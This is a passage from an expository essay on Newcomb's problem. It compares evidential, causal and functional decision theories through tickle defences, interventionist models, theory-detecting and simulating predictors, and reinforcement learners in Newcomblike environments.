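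David Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, thought the defence fails because of people like this. He accepted that a fully rational person who knew her own mind could never face a Newcomb problem, but he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational, including those who can't quite tell how strong their desires are. Huttegger replies that any decision theory needs inputs that real people may be unable to supply. A follower of CDT has to identify all the relevant causal connections, which can be just as hard as knowing one's own desires. He wants to compare the best version of each theory, so he grants the deliberator access to her own beliefs and desires. This is reasonable if the question is what EDT implies, but it is less help to people who lack that access, such as the person with the ice cream.

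### Deliberation that gets stuck

Even if the agent knows herself perfectly, the defence is incomplete, because Eells and Jeffrey described her state at the end of deliberation without showing that deliberation would lead to it. Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation and found that it often would not.

In Huttegger's account of the model, the deliberator has at each moment some probability of ending up with both boxes. That probability rises when taking both boxes currently has the higher expected value under EDT, and falls when taking one box does. Skyrms then added a version of the metatickle, in which the act carries less information as the deliberator becomes more certain what she will do. The gap between the probability of a full box given one-boxing and the probability given two-boxing therefore shrinks smoothly to zero as she approaches certainty of either choice.

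To see what goes wrong, let x be her probability of taking both boxes, and suppose that the gap is 3.2x(1 − x). When she is undecided, at x = 0.5, the gap is 0.8, as it is for a predictor with R = 0.9. The two options are worth the same when

gap × $1,000,000 = $1,000

so one box is ahead as long as the gap exceeds 0.001. Starting from x = 0.5, she drifts towards one box until x is about 0.0003. There the gap is 0.001, the values are equal and she stops. If x fell any further, both boxes would look better and she would drift back. She ends up 99.97% sure that she will take one box, but in Skyrms's words "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Only if she began almost certain of taking both boxes would she end up taking both for sure. CDT forbids taking one box, whereas this deliberator may well do it, so the two theories still disagree.

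Eells replied with a model in which a person feels some urgency to decide and so avoids getting stuck. Huttegger objects that a preference for deciding quickly is not part of EDT, and that adding it creates a new theory instead of defending the old one. He also doubts that urgency alone would lead the person to take two boxes rather than one.

His own answer changes Skyrms's second assumption. Skyrms made the gap depend on how certain the person was about her choice. Huttegger makes it shrink as she learns about her own attitudes, however undecided she remains, and assumes that it doesn't open up again later. With the usual prizes, her deliberation might go through these stages:

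| Probability of a full box if she takes one | Probability if she takes both | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | Direction of drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | $900,000 | $101,000 | Towards one box |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | $700,000 | $301,000 | Towards one box |
| 0.5005 | 0.4995 | $500,500 | $500,500 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | Towards both boxes |

In Skyrms's model, the deliberator stops when the values are equal. Huttegger asks why she should stop, since her act is still correlated with the contents of the box and more thought could reveal something. If she continues, the gap between the two probabilities closes, taking both boxes comes to have the higher value, and she becomes certain of taking both. The even odds in the last row result from a simplification that makes the two probabilities always add up to one. When Huttegger lets them vary separately, she still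 ends up taking both boxes, and she may also become convinced that the opaque box is empty.

Skyrms's obstacle seems to come from an avoidable assumption. But Huttegger in effect assumes what Eells needed, that thinking will remove the correlation, and he concedes that it may not. A person may believe that the predictor knows things about her decision-making that she cannot discover by introspection. He says that such a person does not expect to act with "integrity", because she thinks that something other than her beliefs, desires and decision rule affects what she does. EDT may then favor taking one box. He points out that the correlation need not vanish completely for her to take both boxes, but with a million-dollar prize it has to come very close.

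Whether a gene leaves such a residue depends on how it works. A gene that makes one-boxing feel attractive may leave none, while one that occasionally makes a person's hand close on a single box will leave some. The defence also applies to predictors that don't read genes. Yudkowsky notes that its proponents expect it to lead to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem as well. Followers of EDT who rely on it no longer disagree with CDT about chewing gum, but they also give up the million that EDT was supposed to win from an accurate predictor.

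### Choosing as an intervention

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek offered a different way to reconcile the two theories. They argued that much of the dispute depends on what a person takes as her evidence. She can ask how probable a full box is given that she takes one box, or given an action that causes her to take one box.

The second question treats the choice as an intervention, which overrides the act's usual causes. Medical trials use interventions for this purpose. If people who take a supplement are healthier, that may be because health-conscious people buy it. When researchers assign the supplement at random, taking it is no longer a sign of being health-conscious. Sloman and Hagmayer (2006) argue in *The causal psycho-logic of choice* that an event set by intervention is not diagnostic of its normal causes.

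Stern applies this to smoking with a causal graph in which arrows run from the gene to both smoking and cancer, and from the intervention to smoking. Two variables in the graph are independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or the person knows about a common effect of both. The intervention and the gene have a common effect, smoking, but a person who is still deciding doesn't know whether she will smoke. Her intervention therefore gives her no evidence about the gene. In the blood-test version of Newcomb's problem, the probability of a full box is 0.5 given either intervention, because half the population carries the gene. The expected value of taking one box is $500,000, and that of taking both is $501,000.

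The calculation uses EDT's formula for expected value but reaches CDT's verdict. On this reading, the two theories disagree about what a choice is. A person should treat her choice as a symptom if she sees it as a product of the gene, but not if she sees it as an intervention. Stern reports that Christopher Hitchcock recommends causal models because people who use them have to state which question they are asking.

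Stern also uses the graphs to find new gene cases. Muggsy lives on a planet where either of two genes makes people short. One gene also inclines them to smoke, and the other inclines them to get lung cancer. Muggsy is short and dislikes smoking. If he smokes, he probably has the smoking gene, which would explain his height and make the cancer gene less likely. Suppose that each gene occurs independently in half the population, and that only people with at least one are short. The probability that Muggsy has the cancer gene is 1/2 if he has the smoking gene and 1 if he does not. EDT therefore gives him a reason to smoke, but he has no such reason if he treats his choice as an intervention. The cancer gene has no influence on his inclination to smoke, yet a predictor that read it could still predict better than chance whether a short person smokes.

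*Interventionist decision theory without interventions* (Schwarz 2017) raises three objections to the idea that choices are interventions. One is that there may be no intervention available. If the gene and a person's other traits fully determined her choice, and the predictor erred only because it read them imperfectly, nothing outside those traits would be left to intervene on the choice, yet she would still have a decision to make, as a robot does.

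An outside influence on the act also may not be the person's own. For example, random electrical fluctuations in her muscles could break the link between gene and act, and they would count as interventions in the technical sense. But she doesn't control them, so they are a poor stand-in for her choice.

The remaining objection, which Schwarz credits to earlier work by Stern, concerns people who are unsure of the causal facts. Suppose that someone gives equal credence to two hypotheses. On the first, there is a 90% chance that she will intervene to smoke and a 90% chance that she will get cancer, with no connection between the two. On the second, both chances are 10%. Her overall probability of cancer is 0.5. Intervening to smoke is evidence for the first hypothesis and raises its probability to 0.9. Her probability of cancer then becomes:

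(0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82

She would have a reason to abstain, although she is certain that smoking does not cause cancer. Stern's remedy was to calculate the expected value under each causal hypothesis separately and then average the results, weighting them by the probabilities she had before considering the act. Schwarz observes that she then no longer needs interventions. She can treat "the box is full" and "the box is empty" as the two hypotheses, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more under each, which is ordinary CDT reasoning. The case for two-boxing when the predictor uses a blood test therefore doesn't require anyone to believe that their choices are independent of their genes.

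In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn argues that followers of CDT can take one box once their model includes how beliefs, desires and intentions produce the act. This argument does not seem to justify taking one box when the predictor uses a blood test for the gene. The gene may shape a person's beliefs and desires, but the prediction is based on the gene and would be the same if she had formed other intentions.

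People seem to reason about causes when a scenario describes them. Hagmayer and Sloman reported four experiments in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*. In the first two, participants chose according to the causal structure of a scenario rather than the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. In the other two, they treated choices and interventions similarly. Hagmayer and Sloman also discuss exceptions such as self-deception, in which people draw faulty causal inferences about their own choices.

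If people usually think of their choices as interventions, they should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, yet 65% of Shafir and Tversky's participants took only one. The way the problems are described may explain this. When a gene causes both a habit and a disease, readers can easily see which causal link an intervention would break. But it is unclear what produced the forecast of a program that has somehow analysed a person's answers, so readers could reasonably suspect that their own way of thinking did.

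## A predictor that detects which decision theory a person holds

A predictor can base its forecast on how a person thinks without following her reasoning. It could find out which decision theory she holds, look up what that theory recommends and fill the box accordingly. Neal expects that much of any successful predictor's skill would lie in anticipating each participant's method of deciding, whether or not it is rational. A predictor that detects theories is the plainest kind of endogenous predictor, because a person who changes her theory before the predictor examines her gets a different forecast.

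### What each theory earns

Sjölander models a predictor that detects which decision theory a person holds. Background traits such as age, sex and education may influence the person's decision theory, her beliefs about the problem, her act and the predictor's forecast. Her theory influences her act and may also influence the forecast. The act and the forecast don't influence each other. Her winnings depend only on the act and the forecast.

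Sjölander compares decision theories from the position of a policy-maker who could use education or regulation to get a whole population to adopt one theory, and asks which theory would give people the highest average payoff. He argues that the expected values in EDT and CDT can't be used to answer this, because they rank acts rather than theories and because each theory calculates them differently.

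Let x be the small prize and z the large one. Suppose that everyone holds theory d. Let a be the share of people who then take both boxes, and q the share for whom the predictor forecasts two-boxing. Everyone who takes both boxes gets x, and everyone for whom it forecasts one-boxing finds z in the opaque box. So:

Average payoff under d = x × a + z × (1 − q)

Sjölander assumes that people have correct beliefs about the problem and that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box. Followers of CDT then all take both boxes (a = 1), and followers of EDT never do (a = 0):

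Average payoff under CDT = x + z × (1 − q for CDT)

Average payoff under EDT = z × (1 − q for EDT)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

CDT's advantage = x − z × (q for CDT − q for EDT)

The difference in the last brackets is the *detection gap*, the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing for a CDT follower minus the same probability for an EDT follower. The CDT follower earns more than the EDT follower only if the gap is smaller than x/z, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes.

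| Forecasts of two-boxing among CDT followers | Among EDT followers | Detection gap | CDT average | EDT average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.4 | $301,000 | $700,000 |
| 50.1% | 50% | 0.001 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | $501,000 | $500,000 |

EDT therefore comes out ahead even if the detector is barely better than a coin toss. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, the gap would have to exceed 0.1.

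The detection gap determines whether followers of EDT gain by taking one box, whereas the predictor's accuracy, R, determines whether EDT recommends doing so. In Sjölander's model, EDT recommends one box when the observed gap exceeds x/z. The observed gap is the share of actual two-boxers predicted to take both boxes minus the share of actual one-boxers predicted to do so, which equals 2R − 1 for a predictor with accuracy R. The passport reader, which fills the box for Danes and not for Swedes, has R = 0.9 and so an observed gap of 0.8. But its detection gap is zero, because converting the whole population to EDT or to CDT would change nobody's passport. Half the boxes would be full either way, as in the last row of the table. A predictor that was right about 90% of people whatever theory they held would have a detection gap of 0.8, and followers of EDT would average $900,000 against $101,000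 for followers of CDT.

Sjölander also proposes *personal decision theory*, which recommends the act that would give a person the highest payoff, whereas his version of CDT uses the act's average effect in the population. If smoking would benefit 60% of people and harm the rest, CDT would recommend smoking to everyone, and personal decision theory would recommend it only to the 60%. He proves that personal decision theory does at least as well as any other theory, and CDT at least as well as EDT, if people's beliefs are correct and their theory affects their payoff only through what they do. The proof therefore covers the passport reader but not the detector, where a person's theory also affects her payoff through the forecast. In Newcomb's problem, personal decision theory and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. Sjölander assumes that the predictor treats theories alike if they recommend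 the same act, so the two theories lead to the same payoff.

A theory could also tell people to randomise. Let p be the probability of taking both boxes, and q(p) the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing for someone who randomises with probability p. The average payoff is xp + z(1 − q(p)). Raising p slightly increases this payoff as long as q rises at a rate below x/z, so the best p may lie between 0 and 1. If q(p) were p², for instance, the best p would be 0.0005, and it would earn 25 cents more on average than always taking one box. People could gain more from a predictor that forecast each person's more probable act. Someone who took both boxes 49% of the time would always find the million and would average another $490. Nozick's rule that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises would remove these gains.

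### Choosing principles and choosing an act

Suppose a follower of CDT learns, a month before her examination, that she will face the detector with forecasts of 70% and 30%. Changing her theory before the examination would raise the probability of a full box from 0.3 to 0.7, an expected gain of $400,000, and would later cost her the $1,000 in the transparent box. According to CDT, she should therefore stop following CDT, at least for this problem, if she can.

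Once the boxes are filled, her position is different. Assume that the detector responds only to her theory, so that her act carries no further information about the forecast:

| Theory at the examination | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | $300,000 | $301,000 |
| EDT | $700,000 | $701,000 |

Sjölander's comparison is between a follower of CDT who takes both boxes and a follower of EDT who takes one. But a person standing in front of the boxes is already in one of the rows, and there she gains $1,000 by taking both. This is the causalist's reply to the figures in the previous table. They are a reason to want to have held EDT at the examination, and they leave open which act is best afterwards. If a billionaire paid everyone who believed that the Earth was flat, the belief would be worth having, but the payment wouldn't be evidence for it. (Whether it is fair to judge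 theories by what a predictor pays their followers is a further dispute.)

The lower row is also a problem for EDT. A follower of EDT who knows which theory she holds, and knows the detector's forecast rates, should also prefer $701,000 to $700,000. Once she knows her theory, her act gives her no further evidence about the box, just as an inclination she has noticed can screen off the act from a gene. Sjölander's followers of EDT take one box because he defines the theory by average payoffs in the whole population, given the act alone. If they took their own theory into account, they would take both boxes, and a competent detector would begin to forecast that. His result seems safest as a comparison between principles that lead people to take one box and those that lead them to take two, and is a weak argument for EDT in particular.

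One-boxers and two-boxers can agree about principles when someone else performs the act. *Resolving Newcomb's Problem Perfect Predictor Case*, a LessWrong post, describes a player who submits a program to choose for her, and a human who reads the code before filling the boxes. One-boxers and two-boxers would both submit a program that takes one box. The post then adds cases in which the money is distributed at random, and lets the program take an input before it chooses. If the input reveals which case applies, the best program takes one box if someone filled the boxes after reading its code, and both boxes if the money was distributed at random. A two-boxer can write that program without changing her beliefs about acts.

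*The Newcomb Problem* (Burgess 2004) divides the problem into two stages, before and after the predictor has obtained the information it will use. In the first stage, a person can still influence whether the million goes into the box, so she should commit to taking one box. In the second, Burgess thinks the evidence unequivocally favours taking both. He argues that the high expected payoff for one-boxing rests on evidence she would have only if she took one box, which is merely hypothetical while she deliberates, and that two-boxing is always better on the evidence she actually has. A follower of EDT will dispute the restriction to actual evidence, because EDT compares what each act would reveal.

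Burgess's advice for the first stage assumes that the predictor will examine something the person can still change. She can change her decision theory until the theory detector examines her, but no commitment would help with the passport reader or the blood test.

The two pieces of advice are also in tension. If her commitment is real, she will presumably keep it in the second stage and leave the $1,000 behind, but if she expects to drop it, a good detector may notice. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, accepts that a person can have a reason to intend something without having a reason to do it. On that view, the recommendation to take both boxes is useful in practice mainly to people who reach the second stage uncommitted, most of whom will find an empty box.

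### Spohn's case for a causalist who takes one box

Spohn thinks a causalist should take one box even when the time comes to act. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976 and had accepted the usual explanation of why two-boxers aren't rich, which is that nobody can help it if the world rewards irrationality. He came to find that explanation self-pitying. His alternative keeps CDT but adds to the person's model of her situation.

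An ordinary causal model of the problem contains the act, the forecast and the money. Spohn's *reflexive* model adds the "decision situation", which consists of the beliefs and desires on which the person bases her decision and the intention they produce. The decision situation causes her act, and she can then ask what else it causes.

In Eells's earlier model of this kind, a hidden factor influences both the forecast and the decision situation. By the metatickle argument, a person in that position should take both boxes. Spohn removes the hidden factor and lets the decision situation influence the forecast directly. Deciding on one box then helps to cause the million to be there and also causes the person to take only that box. Every arrow in the model runs forward in time, and CDT favours deciding on one box because that decision has the better effects.

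Spohn illustrates the difference with smoking. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he thinks a person with the desire should smoke. But if the desire itself causes cancer by some route that doesn't involve smoking, a rational person who knew this would not want the desire, and so would not smoke. Spohn therefore recommends one-boxing only when the forecast responds to the person's own decision.

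The decision can influence the forecast only if it exists before the forecast is made, yet many participants hear about the problem only after the predictor has finished. Spohn therefore holds that a rational person was already committed to taking one box before she deliberated, much as people have many settled beliefs they have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. The predictor could have detected this commitment by observing how consistently rational she was. Spohn concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

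Neal objects to Spohn's assumption on the ground that people do reconsider. The objection applies even to the theory detector, where the assumption is most plausible because someone who has held a decision theory for years has in a sense already decided. A person may hold EDT at the examination and then come to accept CDT in the hours after the boxes are filled. She still has a 70% chance of a full box, and now she also takes the $1,000. Spohn counts people as decided only if they also intend not to reconsider. With that condition, his model describes a settled one-boxer correctly and explains why it is good to be one. It helps someone who is still undecided in front of the boxes much less, because nothing she decides now can have influenced the forecast.

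### Decisions and decision rules

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents principles and acts as separate variables. In a mechanised graph, each ordinary variable is paired with a second variable that determines how it responds to its causes. For a decision, this second variable is the *decision rule*, which specifies what the agent would do given each thing it might observe. In the standard problem there is nothing relevant to observe, so the rule is simply "take one box" or "take both". The rule is still distinct from the act, because the prediction can depend on the rule but not on the act, which happens later.

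In the graph of Newcomb's problem, the rule influences the act, and it also influences the forecast by way of the predictor's method. The act and the forecast together determine the money. The theories then differ in what they do with this graph:

| Theory | Calculation | Opaque box | Both boxes transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Treats the act as evidence about the rule, and so about the forecast | One box | Both |
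| CDT | Sets the act and cuts its link to the rule | Both | Both |
| Updateless CDT | Sets the rule, with ordinary causation | One box | One box |
| FDT | Sets the rule, with logical dependence as well | One box | One box |

CDT intervenes on the act, which doesn't change the forecast, just as intervening on smoking doesn't change whether a person has the gene. Intervening on the rule that produces the act changes both the act and the forecast. A fully causal theory can therefore recommend taking one box if it evaluates rules instead of acts. MacDermott and colleagues call this theory updateless CDT.

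The last column shows what "updateless" adds. In this variant the person can see into both boxes, and the predictor has put in the million only if it forecast that she would take just that box *on seeing it full*. Followers of EDT and CDT who see the million take both boxes. The predictor is right 99% of the time, so it nearly always leaves that box empty for them, and they average $11,000. Both would have bound themselves beforehand to take one box on seeing the million, since that would have raised their average to $990,010. MacDermott and colleagues observe that someone who acts as she would have bound herself to act gets the same result without any binding. She has to choose a rule and evaluate it as if she had not yet looked into the boxes, because once she takes account of the million in front of her, leaving the $1,000 seems pointless.

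A causalist can accept every arrow in these graphs. She will agree that the forecast depends on her rule, but say that it depends on the rule she had when the predictor made the forecast, and that she can now choose only her act. MacDermott and colleagues make clear that to take one box on causal grounds, someone has to believe that in deciding she settles her rule and not just this one act. The graph can't establish that belief. With the passport reader, the belief wouldn't matter because no arrow runs from the rule to the forecast, so updateless CDT would take both boxes.

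The same distinction suggests a way to measure a detection gap. MacDermott and colleagues note that CDT depends on what would happen if an experimenter assigned acts at random, and updateless CDT on what would happen if the experimenter assigned rules. Before the examination, an experimenter could teach a random half of the participants to reason as one-boxers and the other half to reason as two-boxers. The detection gap would be the difference between the two halves in how often the predictor forecast two-boxing. Assigning acts after the examination would not measure the gap, because the two halves would have the same share of full boxes however the predictor worked.

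A decision theory differs slightly from a rule, although Sjölander regards his variable for the theory as similar in spirit. The theory is a way of working out what to do, so a detector that has identified it must still work out what it recommends. Knowing that a predictor detects theories is not enough to say what a follower of FDT should do, because FDT's recommendation depends on whether the predictor takes this second step. If it forecasts two-boxing for every follower of FDT without considering what FDT recommends, the forecast doesn't depend on the output of their procedure, so FDT recommends both boxes and the forecast is right. If it does work out what FDT recommends, FDT recommends one box, and the forecast is again right.

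### Learning agents

Some agents have no decision theory to detect, only habits that they adjust according to results. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies programs that learn from rewards in environments that respond to their *policy*, the probability with which they take each act. One example is a self-driving car. If it chose at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively, other drivers wouldn't know which to expect, and careful driving might well look better. But once a cautious model of car is common and people know how it behaves, they cut in front of it, which increases travel times and removes some of the safety benefit.

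Their version of Newcomb's problem has a small prize of 5 and a large one of 10, and the predictor responds to the policy. If the program takes one box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p. So:

Average reward for taking one box = 10p

Average reward for taking both boxes = 10p + 5

Average reward for the policy = p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

For any p, taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one. A program that keeps a running estimate of what each act pays, and increasingly takes the act with the higher estimate, will therefore come to take both boxes. It averages 9.5 at p = 0.9, but only 5 once it always takes both boxes, which is half of what it would get by always taking one.

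Bell and colleagues prove that this result holds more generally. If such a learner's estimates become accurate, it comes to choose the acts with the highest estimates, and its policy converges, then the policy must be *ratifiable*. This means that every act it takes must be the best one available, given that the learner follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes. A learner that stops experimenting too soon can settle on taking one box, because it never learns what taking both would have paid.

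Other learners never settle on a policy in Death in Damascus, a problem in which Death predicts a traveller's policy and waits in the city where he expects to find her. The only ratifiable policy is to choose Damascus and Aleppo with equal probability, but these learners nearly always take whichever option currently looks better.

The learner drifts towards taking two boxes because it estimates the value of individual acts. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which a learner that estimates the value of whole policies ends up with the policy that has the highest evidential payoff. Here that policy is always taking one box, since 5 + 5p is greatest when p is 1. The split between judging acts and judging principles thus appears even in programs that were given no arguments about Newcomb's problem.

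The result also depends on what the predictor tracks. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of the problem, the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. With R = 0.9 and the same prizes, taking one box pays 9 on average and taking both pays 6. The learner that moved towards taking both boxes when the predictor responded to its policy would now learn to take one.

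## A predictor that simulates the person's reasoning

A predictor that works by detecting someone's decision theory is little use if she has no settled theory or applies one carelessly. A predictor could instead copy her mind into a computer, let the copy deliberate about the boxes, and predict that she will choose what the copy chooses. This predictor is endogenous, because if she had different principles, her copy would have them too.

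In Neal's description, the predictor measures the participant's brain and body in great detail while she waits in the examination room. A computer then simulates her deliberation faster than she will carry it out, so the result is ready before she reaches the boxes. The simulation must also include the room, since her surroundings affect her thoughts, and the real room must be sealed off from outside events that the computer could not foresee.

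### Why near-perfect accuracy may require a copy

Neal argues that a predictor can reach an accuracy of, say, 0.9999 only by simulating the person's reasoning. Sorting people into narrower categories improves predictions at first. But once the categories take into account the strengths of individual connections between brain cells, each participant differs greatly from everyone the predictor has studied, and statistics about other people stop helping. The predictor then needs to know how brains work and to simulate this person's deliberation. Some choices depend on accidents during that deliberation, such as an old memory that happens to surface or a pencil lead that breaks during a calculation.

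Neal had made the same argument twenty years earlier in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). He challenged anyone who takes the problem seriously as a paradox to give at least a hint of how the predictor could work without simulating the person's reasoning or relying on backward causation.

The claim is most convincing for people who are still open to persuasion. If someone has defended two-boxing in print for thirty years, a predictor hardly needs a brain scan to predict their choice. But even a few undecided people limit the predictor's accuracy. If 1% of participants could go either way and the predictor can only guess about them, its accuracy can't exceed 99.5%, even if it is right about everyone else.

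It is unclear whether anyone could build such a simulation. Classical physics would allow it in principle, but quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, because nobody can duplicate a quantum state without disturbing the original. But thought may depend only on coarser features of the brain, which a predictor could measure well enough. Neal guesses that a close simulation is possible in principle, but that for some participants it would quite often choose differently from the original. A program running on an ordinary computer would be much easier to predict, because a predictor could copy its state exactly. Neal doesn't count this case as the standard problem, which is about how humans should choose, and he is not sure that the right choice would be the same for a machine.

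### One procedure in two places

Under FDT, the copy matters because it runs the person's own decision algorithm. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, treat an agent as one instance of a decision algorithm, combined with beliefs and preferences. The same algorithm can have many instances, so when a follower of FDT imagines hers giving a different output, she imagines every instance giving it, including the one in the predictor's computer.

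A follower of FDT compares the $1,000,000 she gets if both she and her copy follow the procedure to "one box" with the $1,000 she gets if both follow it to "both boxes". A causalist also considers what she would get if she took both boxes after her copy had taken one. The follower of FDT considers that case only as an error by the predictor.

The same disagreement arises without any predictor. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a prisoner, Twinky, whom the police have arrested with her clone. Each gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Neither cares what happens to the other. Confessing shortens Twinky's sentence whatever her clone does, so CDT recommends it, and Schwarz agrees, but FDT recommends silence.

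The case for silence is strongest when the clone is exact and the two cells are identical, down to what each prisoner sees and hears. If nothing random intervenes, the two must then choose alike, and the only possible outcomes are one year each and five years each. A causalist can admit this and still confess, because Twinky's confession has no effect on the other prisoner's choice. But the argument for confessing compares four outcomes, two of which can't happen, and some philosophers drawn to two-boxing give up CDT because of this case.

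### The chooser who may be the copy

Another argument for one-boxing keeps CDT but changes what the person believes about her situation. If a detailed simulation of a person is conscious, then two people deliberate about the boxes, and neither can tell which one she is. The simulated person seems to herself to be standing in a room with two boxes. But her decision comes before the predictor fills the real box, and it causes the predictor to put the million in or leave it out.

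The real person's winnings then depend on both of them:

| | She is real, copy takes one | She is real, copy takes both | She is the copy, real person takes one | She is the copy, real person takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Advantage of one box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

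Suppose that she wants the real person to do well, whichever of the two she is, and let p be the probability that she is the copy. Then:

Advantage of one box under CDT = p × $1,000,000 − (1 − p) × $1,000

This is positive whenever p exceeds 1/1001, or just under 0.1%. Neal sets p at one half, because nothing the person knows favours either possibility, and gets an advantage of $499,500. The predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the advantage, which is the same whatever the other one, person or simulation, chooses.

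EDT also favours one box, by $999,000 × R. When R is close to 1, this is twice the causal figure, because a follower of EDT also counts her choice as evidence about what the other one chooses, while a causalist counts only her own contribution.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson arrived at the idea independently and described it in a blog post in November 2005. David Lewis had come close in 1979, when he called simulation the best method of prediction and imagined a flesh-and-blood replica of himself facing a replica of his own decision problem. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others discussed such a replica without noticing that they might be the replica.

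The argument also weakens the case for two-boxing based on a friend who knows what is in the boxes and would always signal "both". Neal pointed out in 2006 that the predictor may simulate the person without simulating the friend. A friend who was present and understood the situation would recommend taking one box.

### Consciousness, sympathy and the rules of the problem

The argument assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. Some philosophers think that a simulation could behave exactly like a person and feel nothing. If they are right, a participant who has feelings would know that she is real, and Neal would take both boxes, as he would with a predictor that uses categories.

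A causalist who merely doubts functionalism should still take one box unless she is at least 99.8% sure that the simulation isn't conscious. Let c be her probability that it is conscious, and suppose that if it is, she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. Then her probability of being the simulation is p = c/2, which exceeds 1/1001 as long as c is above 0.2%.

The same arithmetic applies to someone who only suspects that the predictor uses simulation, a case Neal sets aside. If she puts the probability of a conscious simulation at half a percent, she should take one box, even if the predictor claims to look only at passports. This is uncomfortable for a causalist because, with these prizes, her answer to every version of Newcomb's problem can depend on a possibility that most people would ignore.

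Sympathy is the more doubtful assumption. The predictor will presumably switch off the simulation soon after the simulated person chooses, so if she cares only about herself, she gains nothing from either choice. She should then decide as if she were real, and CDT recommends both boxes. Neal considers it bizarre for her not to care about the real person, since the two have nearly identical thoughts and neither is ever sure which one she is. He also doubts that this kind of selfishness is coherent, because a person changes from minute to minute, and someone who cares only about exactly who she is now should not care about her own future either.

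That last argument seems too quick. People commonly care about their own future in a way that they would not care about a duplicate's, and a decision theory is normally supposed to apply whatever people care about. But the argument works even if the simulated person cares very little about the real one. If she values a dollar for the real person at only one cent, and p is one half, the possible loss is still $1,000 and the possible gain is worth $10,000 to her. Neal's 2006 paper avoids the issue with a version in which the person always meant to give the money to a good cause, so she has the same reason to want the box full whether she is real or simulated.

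Neither change gives Twinky a causal reason to stay silent. She and her clone each care only about their own sentence, and even if she is unsure which of the two she is, confessing shortens her own. Uncertainty about one's identity can therefore lead a causalist to one-box without leading her to cooperate with a selfish copy. FDT recommends both one-boxing and cooperating, and does not require the copy to be conscious or kind.

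This case may not count as Newcomb's problem. In the standard version, the participant knows that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. Here she can't be sure of that, because she may be the simulation whose choice will determine what goes in. Neal thinks one can reasonably disqualify the case for this reason, but then Newcomb's problem with near-perfect prediction would be impossible. If the case does qualify, EDT and CDT agree about it. Either way, the intuition that one-boxing is obviously right with a near-perfect predictor gives less support to EDT.

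One-boxers lose less if their intuition never depended on the simulation. Many are moved simply by the predictor's record, in which people who take one box become rich and people who take both don't, and they would still take one box if the predictor's method were unknown. Neal answers that they can't have a clear idea of that record without imagining how a predictor could achieve it.

The predictor must also keep the copy from finding out that it is a copy. Suppose the real box has a scratch on the lid that the simulation leaves out, and the participant knows this. When she sees the scratch, she knows that she is real, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. FDT does too, because the computer never ran her decision procedure on what she now sees. The best procedure is to take one box if there is no scratch and both if there is. The prediction is then wrong, because her copy sees no scratch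 and takes one box, while she takes both.

### Several unreliable copies

If a single copy is unreliable, the predictor can run several with random variations and forecast whatever most of them choose. Neal works through the case of three copies when the participant knows the method. Suppose that she and each of the copies take one box with probability s. At least two of the three copies then take one box with probability

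q = 3s²(1 − s) + s³

and her average payoff is

$1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − s)

The payoff is highest when s is about 0.99983, which means taking both boxes roughly once in 6,000 times. This earns eight cents more than always taking one box, because a single copy that takes both boxes can't change the majority, so a small chance of taking both hardly ever costs the million. If the large prize were only $10,000, the best policy would be to take both boxes 1.7% of the time, for a gain of about $8.43.

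The participant can reach the same answer from the inside. She has a 1/4 chance of being the real person and a 3/4 chance of being a copy. If she is a copy, her choice matters only when the other two disagree, which has probability 2s(1 − s). So:

Advantage of one box = 3/4 × 2s(1 − s) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000

At the best value of s the advantage is zero, so she has no reason to regret the result of her randomising. Neal concludes that it is a mistake to treat the person and her copies as one person who must always make the same choice.

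The formula is less favorable to CDT than Neal's case of a single copy. If the participant is sure that all the others take both boxes, s is 0 and the advantage of taking one box is −$250, because no single copy can swing the majority. CDT therefore recommends that she take both boxes too. She and her copies can all reason this way, in which case the real person leaves with $1,000. A follower of FDT avoids this outcome because she chooses s for all of them at once. However, the participant has to be almost certain about the others for CDT to recommend both boxes. With these prizes, it recommends one box once she gives each of the others a chance of just over 1 in 6,000 of taking one box.

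### How much of a person the predictor must model

If someone decides by counting the letters in a sentence she has just made up, a predictor needs something close to a complete copy of her, because any memory or mood could affect the sentence. For this reason, Aaronson calls Newcomb's problem "you-complete", a play on "complete", computer scientists' term for the hardest problems in a given class.

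Defenders of FDT often need much less than a simulation of the whole person. A person who has thought about the problem may settle it with a short argument that does not depend on her childhood or the weather. An acquaintance who knows the argument can tell that she will take one box without knowing what she would draw on a blank sheet of paper. On this view, the procedure that makes the decision is what matters, and it is a small part of her. Anyone who correctly works out its output has in effect run it, with or without a computer, so Yudkowsky and Soares could let their predictor use scratch paper.

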